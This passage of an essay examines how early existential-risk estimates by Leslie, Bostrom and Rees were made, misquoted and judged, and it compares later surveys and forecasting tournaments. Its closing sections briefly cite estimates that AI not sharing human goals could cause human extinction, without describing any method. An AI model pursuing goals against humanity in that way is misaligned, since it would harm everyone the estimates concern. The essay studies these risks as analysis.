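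### Reviews and the charge of pessimism

Tickell, a former British diplomat, found the book persuasive and thought-provoking, but did not accept the odds. He expected readers to remember how many earlier forecasts of apocalypse had failed. He agreed that environmental problems were getting worse, but denied that they threatened civilisation's survival. He took terrorism and scientific accidents more seriously, and said there were no easy answers to them. His optimism came from a "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense", at least once people had recognised the problems.

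The failed forecasts are fairer evidence against Rees than against Leslie or Bostrom, because many people could survive the civilisational setback Rees considered and record that it had been correctly predicted. Nobody would be left to do that after an extinction. Still, most of the earlier forecasters were not talking about engineered viruses, and Tickell offered no odds of his own.

Rees told Vision that people who called him too pessimistic were "themselves in denial" about the power that technology would give to individuals and small groups, and that only an optimist could call something as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war unlikely. This is a weak defence of his figure, because a critic could take the danger very seriously, put its probability at 20%, and still call it unlikely.

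The philosopher A. C. Grayling, in *Apocalypse Now*, was more favourable and found no scaremongering in the book. He reported the odds as humankind's chance of surviving the century, but added "at least without one or more major catastrophes". *Smile!*, the New York Press review, correctly gave them as the odds for "our civilization".

### How the figure became a 50% risk of extinction

Much of the publicity for Rees's book was less careful. The blurb on the Australian bookseller QBD's page for *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?* gives "our species" only a 50/50 chance of surviving the century, and a publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's gives "humanity" the same odds. Penguin's *Our Final Century* page advertises a journey through "all the things which could wipe out mankind", under the subtitle about a 50/50 threat to humanity's survival. CSER, the Cambridge research centre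 that Rees co-founded, repeats the blurb on its own *Our Final Century* page, beneath two subtitles, one about whether civilisation will survive and the other about whether the human race will.

Rees corrected the mistake more than once. In the Vision interview, he denied that he was predicting the end of the world. When the interviewer then called 50-50 odds of survival "rather horrendous", Rees repeated that he meant the survival of civilisation. In his 2014 lecture, he said of the book, "I didn't think we'd wipe ourselves out." He also noted that his publisher had deleted the title's question mark and that the American publishers had renamed the book.

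Rees shares the blame with the publishers. In the prologue he wrote that one person's error "could do us all in", and he moved from the odds for civilisation to the possible loss of life's entire future in consecutive sentences, so a hurried reader could easily confuse the two. According to Bible Study Tools' summary of a June 2003 Reuters story, Rees calculated that the odds of an "apocalyptic disaster" had risen to about 50% from 20% a hundred years earlier. The prologue contains no such calculation, and no known natural hazard comes anywhere near 20% a century.

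*A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving* (Yetman, November 2026) still repeated this misreading, presenting the prediction as even odds that "we'd survive the century".

### Rees's later views

Rees returned to the subject in *On the Future* (2018). In *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, an Undark interview about the book, Mark Wolverton suggested that Rees had become cautiously more optimistic, but Rees did not quite agree. As he had in 2003, he thought it "most unlikely" that the species would be wiped out, but he expected "a bumpy ride through this century" and said that we would be lucky to avoid major setbacks that spread around the world. The dangers he named were the pressure of a larger and more demanding population on the environment and the misuse of new technologies, including artificial intelligence.

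Rees accepted Pinker's evidence that most people were better off than in any earlier era, but he did not share Pinker's optimism, for two reasons. The first was the danger of rare, enormous disasters. The second was that he doubted our institutions are ethically better than medieval ones, because medieval people could do little about their miserable lives, whereas modern technology could give everyone a good life and does not. In *Astrophysicist Martin Rees* (Philps, 2019), he discussed calling himself a scientific optimist but a political pessimist.

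Rees gave Undark no new odds, and the event he described had become vaguer. In the 2003 prologue, he asked whether present civilisation would survive to 2100. By 2018 he was asking whether civilisation would avoid "major setbacks", which it could survive. Such setbacks are presumably more likely than collapse, so his later remarks do not show whether he still gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving.

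## How were the three figures used and judged afterwards?

Bostrom did the most to bring the three figures together, and he used them to argue that scholars were neglecting human extinction. Later researchers added new estimates of the total risk, most of which were also based on opinion, and some of these researchers criticised that method.

### The joint list

The list of estimates in Bostrom's IEET article also appeared in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (Bostrom 2006), published in January 2006 in *Global Agenda*, the World Economic Forum's annual magazine. Bostrom cited Leslie, Rees, Posner and himself. He quoted Rees exactly, as giving odds for "our present civilization", and said that Leslie put the risk of extinction above 30%, which is a fair reading of Leslie's hedged wording.

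The list was less accurate in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2007). Bostrom wrote that Rees put the odds of humanity surviving the century at no better than 50%, the same mistake that Rees's publishers had made. The mistake matters more here because the paper carefully separates extinction from the collapse of civilisation. Bostrom also says it is hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but never recover from. If he is right, much of Rees's 50% covers outcomes that are neither extinction nor existential disaster.

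In the 2007 paper, Bostrom says that his 25% figure had "no time limit", so anyone who quotes it as a risk for this century is adding a limit he did not set.

Leslie, Bostrom and Rees kept being cited together partly because there was hardly anyone else to cite. Bostrom counted about three serious books and one major paper on extinction risk in recent years. The books were by Leslie, Rees and Posner, and the paper was his own.

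In October 2021, Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk* still listed Leslie's and Bostrom's figures. It converted Leslie's 30% over five centuries to about 9% per century, but the correct conversion is 6.9%. A risk of 9% per century would compound to nearly 38% over five centuries.

### The case for more research

In 2006 Bostrom complained that humanity had not spent even a few million dollars on working out how to survive. As in his 2002 paper, his argument required only that the risk not be negligible.

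He also noted that his list might be biased, because people who think the risk is large may be more likely to write books about it, which would make the published estimates too high. But in both articles he still stressed that everyone who had seriously studied the matter agreed that the risk was considerable. If the bias is real, this agreement is weak evidence, because the people writing the books would mostly be those who were already worried.

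In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) accepted that the chance of extinction this century might be very low, but argued that preventing it could still have a high expected value because it would protect all future human lives. As an example, he estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing asteroid impacts large enough to cause extinction.

A later article by Ćirković, Sandberg and Matheny, *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?*, quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that about 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasts as long as a typical successful species. On that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 500 million lives on average. The argument requires counting possible future people much as one counts living people, which many people don't do.

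### The Oxford and Cambridge institutes

Bostrom and Rees both went on to build research institutions. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. According to the institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* page, global catastrophic risk was one of its four research programmes, and Rees wrote the foreword to the essay collection that Bostrom co-edited. The institute held a conference on these risks in July 2008. Bostrom thought it might be the first to consider the full range of them, according to Reason's report from the event, *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* Rees later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

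These facts show that the same people were involved, but not that the figures created the field. Both men had written far more about the dangers than a single percentage, and nothing here shows that a donor or a university acted because of the 25% or the 50%. The clearest link between the early estimates and the work of the Future of Humanity Institute is the institute's interest in collecting more of them. According to its *Reports* page, its first research report was a survey of the people at the 2008 conference.

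### Later totals

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported participants' best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median for human extinction from all causes was 19%. For superintelligent AI, the median was 5% both for a disaster that killed at least a billion people and for extinction, which suggests that participants expected an AI disaster on that scale to kill everyone. By contrast, the medians for weapons based on nanotechnology were 10% for at least a billion deaths and 5% for extinction.

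The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take it "with a grain of salt". They mentioned biases such as unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger a higher total probability when it is split into parts. The respondents were also not a random sample, since they were attending a conference on catastrophe.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom wrote that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, put the risk over the next hundred years at one in six. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a Cambridge scholar's review of the research, reports that Ord said he meant only to show the right order of magnitude.

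The Forecasting Research Institute took a more structured approach in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, made forecasts, argued about them in teams for months and then revised them. For the tournament, extinction meant the world's population falling below 5,000.

| Estimate | Event | Time horizon | Method | Probability |
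|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Human extinction | To 2100 | Median guess of conference participants | 19% |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Existential disaster | 21st century | His impression of typical estimates | 10–20% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential disaster | 100 years | One author's judgement, danger by danger | 1 in 6 (17%) |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Human extinction | To 2100 | Median after team discussion | 6% |
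| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | To 2100 | Median after team discussion | 1% |

Converted to a single century, Leslie's two estimates happen to be close to the tournament's. His estimate before considering the doomsday argument, about 1%, matches the superforecasters', and his estimate after considering it, 6.9%, is close to the experts'.

The two groups had hardly converged by the end of the tournament, and it is not obvious which to believe. The experts know more about the dangers, but people who already think extinction likely are more inclined to specialise in it, which is the publication bias Bostrom described. The superforecasters have proved their skill, but over much shorter periods than the 78 years to 2100. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, note that superforecasters' success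 falls significantly when they predict more than 12 months ahead.

### The Stern Review's 0.1%

Some writers cite an extinction risk of 0.1% a year from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. The economist Nicholas Stern used this figure as a modelling assumption when deciding how much weight to give to harm to people a century later. He thought it wrong to count people for less merely because they would be born later, but he allowed for the possibility that humanity would die out before they were born.

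At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 0.905. Before any adjustment for future people being richer, the welfare of people living a century from now therefore gets about 90% of the weight of welfare today. At 1.5% a year, it would get less than a quarter. Stern needed a small number so that future welfare would keep substantial weight in the model, and 0.1% did this whether or not it was a good forecast.

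The same arithmetic gives a 9.5% chance of extinction within the century, and the Global Challenges Foundation used that number in a 2016 report. In *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (The Atlantic, 2016), Robinson Meyer wrote that the Stern Review had "estimated" the risk, and repeated the foundation's claim that, for a typical person, death in an extinction event is over five times likelier than death in a car crash. The Slashdot user HughPickens.com posted a summary, *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, that attributed the 0.1% to the foundation and presented Stern's assumption as a finding about the risk from climate change or accidental nuclear war.

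### Criticism of the method

Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, judged that no existing estimate of extinction risk was based on a rigorous method. Beard, Rowe and Fox rated ten methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups and usefulness. They rated individual subjective opinion high for accessibility, low to medium for rigour, low for usefulness and very low for handling of uncertainty.

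Beard and colleagues named Rees's figure as an example of an opinion given without clear reasoning. This is a little harsh, since Rees gave many reasons for worry, though not for 50% specifically. They were kinder to Bostrom. They thought he had reached his figure by adjusting a prior in the light of the evidence, though his paper shows no such calculation. They also repeated the old mistake of describing Rees's number as a probability of human extinction, even though they were specialists reviewing the quality of these estimates.

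The doomsday argument fared worse, with very low ratings for everything except accessibility. But Beard and colleagues thought such arguments could still help people choose a prior, which matters more when there is so little evidence to correct it.

One of their complaints applies to all three early authors. Experts tend to give a precise number and soften it with vague language, such as "perhaps as high as" or "no better than", even though a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are. A range would have told readers more, though others might soon have reduced it to a single number. Rowe and Beard observed in an earlier working paper, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (2018), that journalists and policymakers often turn ranges and bounds into single predictions, as many writers did with the three early figures.

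Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to use structured methods more often, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a question, read an anonymous summary of the others' answers and reasons, and then answer again. They also recommended giving each danger its own probability, much as Bracewell had urged Leslie to do. But more elaborate calculation does not guarantee a better answer. Beard and colleagues describe two groups of researchers who used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and whose results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

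Collecting more opinions helps only if they are at least partly independent. Aird warned that the estimates in his database are unlikely to be independent. Bostrom had read Leslie and Rees, Sandberg and Ord were Bostrom's colleagues, and most later estimators had read several of them. When such people all give figures between 10% and 20%, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

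### Are rough numbers worth publishing?

Rowe and Beard's best argument for rough numbers is that different uses require different degrees of accuracy. An insurer needs a good estimate of how likely a disaster is. Someone deciding which of two dangers to tackle first needs to know only which is more likely. People who want to draw attention to a neglected problem, or to agree that it deserves some work, may need only a rough lower bound, which is how Bostrom used the early figures.

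Numbers also make disagreement visible. Posner called the risk of extinction "significant", a word two readers could both accept even if one thought the risk was 1% and the other 40%. Leslie's 5% and 30% at least let a critic see how much the doomsday argument contributed to his estimate.

The argument against giving a number is that a wrong or overconfident one can lead to worse decisions than none at all, especially if it repeats people's existing biases. Rowe and Beard also warn that people can easily misapply a figure produced for one purpose to another, as they did with Stern's 0.1%. Rees did not divide his total among the dangers, so no one can use it to decide whether to spend money on laboratory safety or on arms control.

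On balance, publishing a rough number still seems better than calling the risk "significant", provided the author states which event and period the number covers and gives an honest range. None of Leslie, Bostrom and Rees met all of these conditions.

### The shift towards AI

Scientists have better evidence about natural dangers than about human-made ones. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate, based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived, that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. That is about 0.01% per century, roughly a hundredth of even the superforecasters' total. The estimate may miss ways that modern societies are more fragile than prehistoric ones, but it would have to be far too low for natural dangers to make up a large share of that total.

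Nearly all of the risk in every total therefore comes from human activity, where ÓhÉigeartaigh finds far greater uncertainty. He thinks nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage could be catastrophic, but finds it unclear how plausible they are as causes of extinction. He thinks the greatest direct risk could plausibly come from technologies that nobody has developed yet.

Opinions about which technology is most dangerous have changed a great deal. Computers were only one of Leslie's 23 dangers, and Bostrom ranked superintelligence fourth, well behind nanotechnology. In 2008 the Oxford participants gave AI and nanotechnology weapons the same 5% chance of causing extinction. Ord later put the risk from AI that does not share human goals at one in ten, about 60% of his total, and the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions nanotechnology only briefly in his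 review, among technologies that remain theoretical.

The tournament's forecasters also considered AI the most likely cause of extinction by 2100, but the experts' median estimate was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. AI therefore accounts for most of their disagreement about the total risk. Opinion also matters most in estimates of AI risk, since every source on the subject that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied on it.

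In the largest survey that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, 2,778 published AI researchers were asked about the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or an equally bad outcome. Depending on the question's wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. These percentages are shares of respondents, not estimates of the risk itself. The survey took place in 2023, and AI has advanced so much since then that the respondents might well answer differently today.
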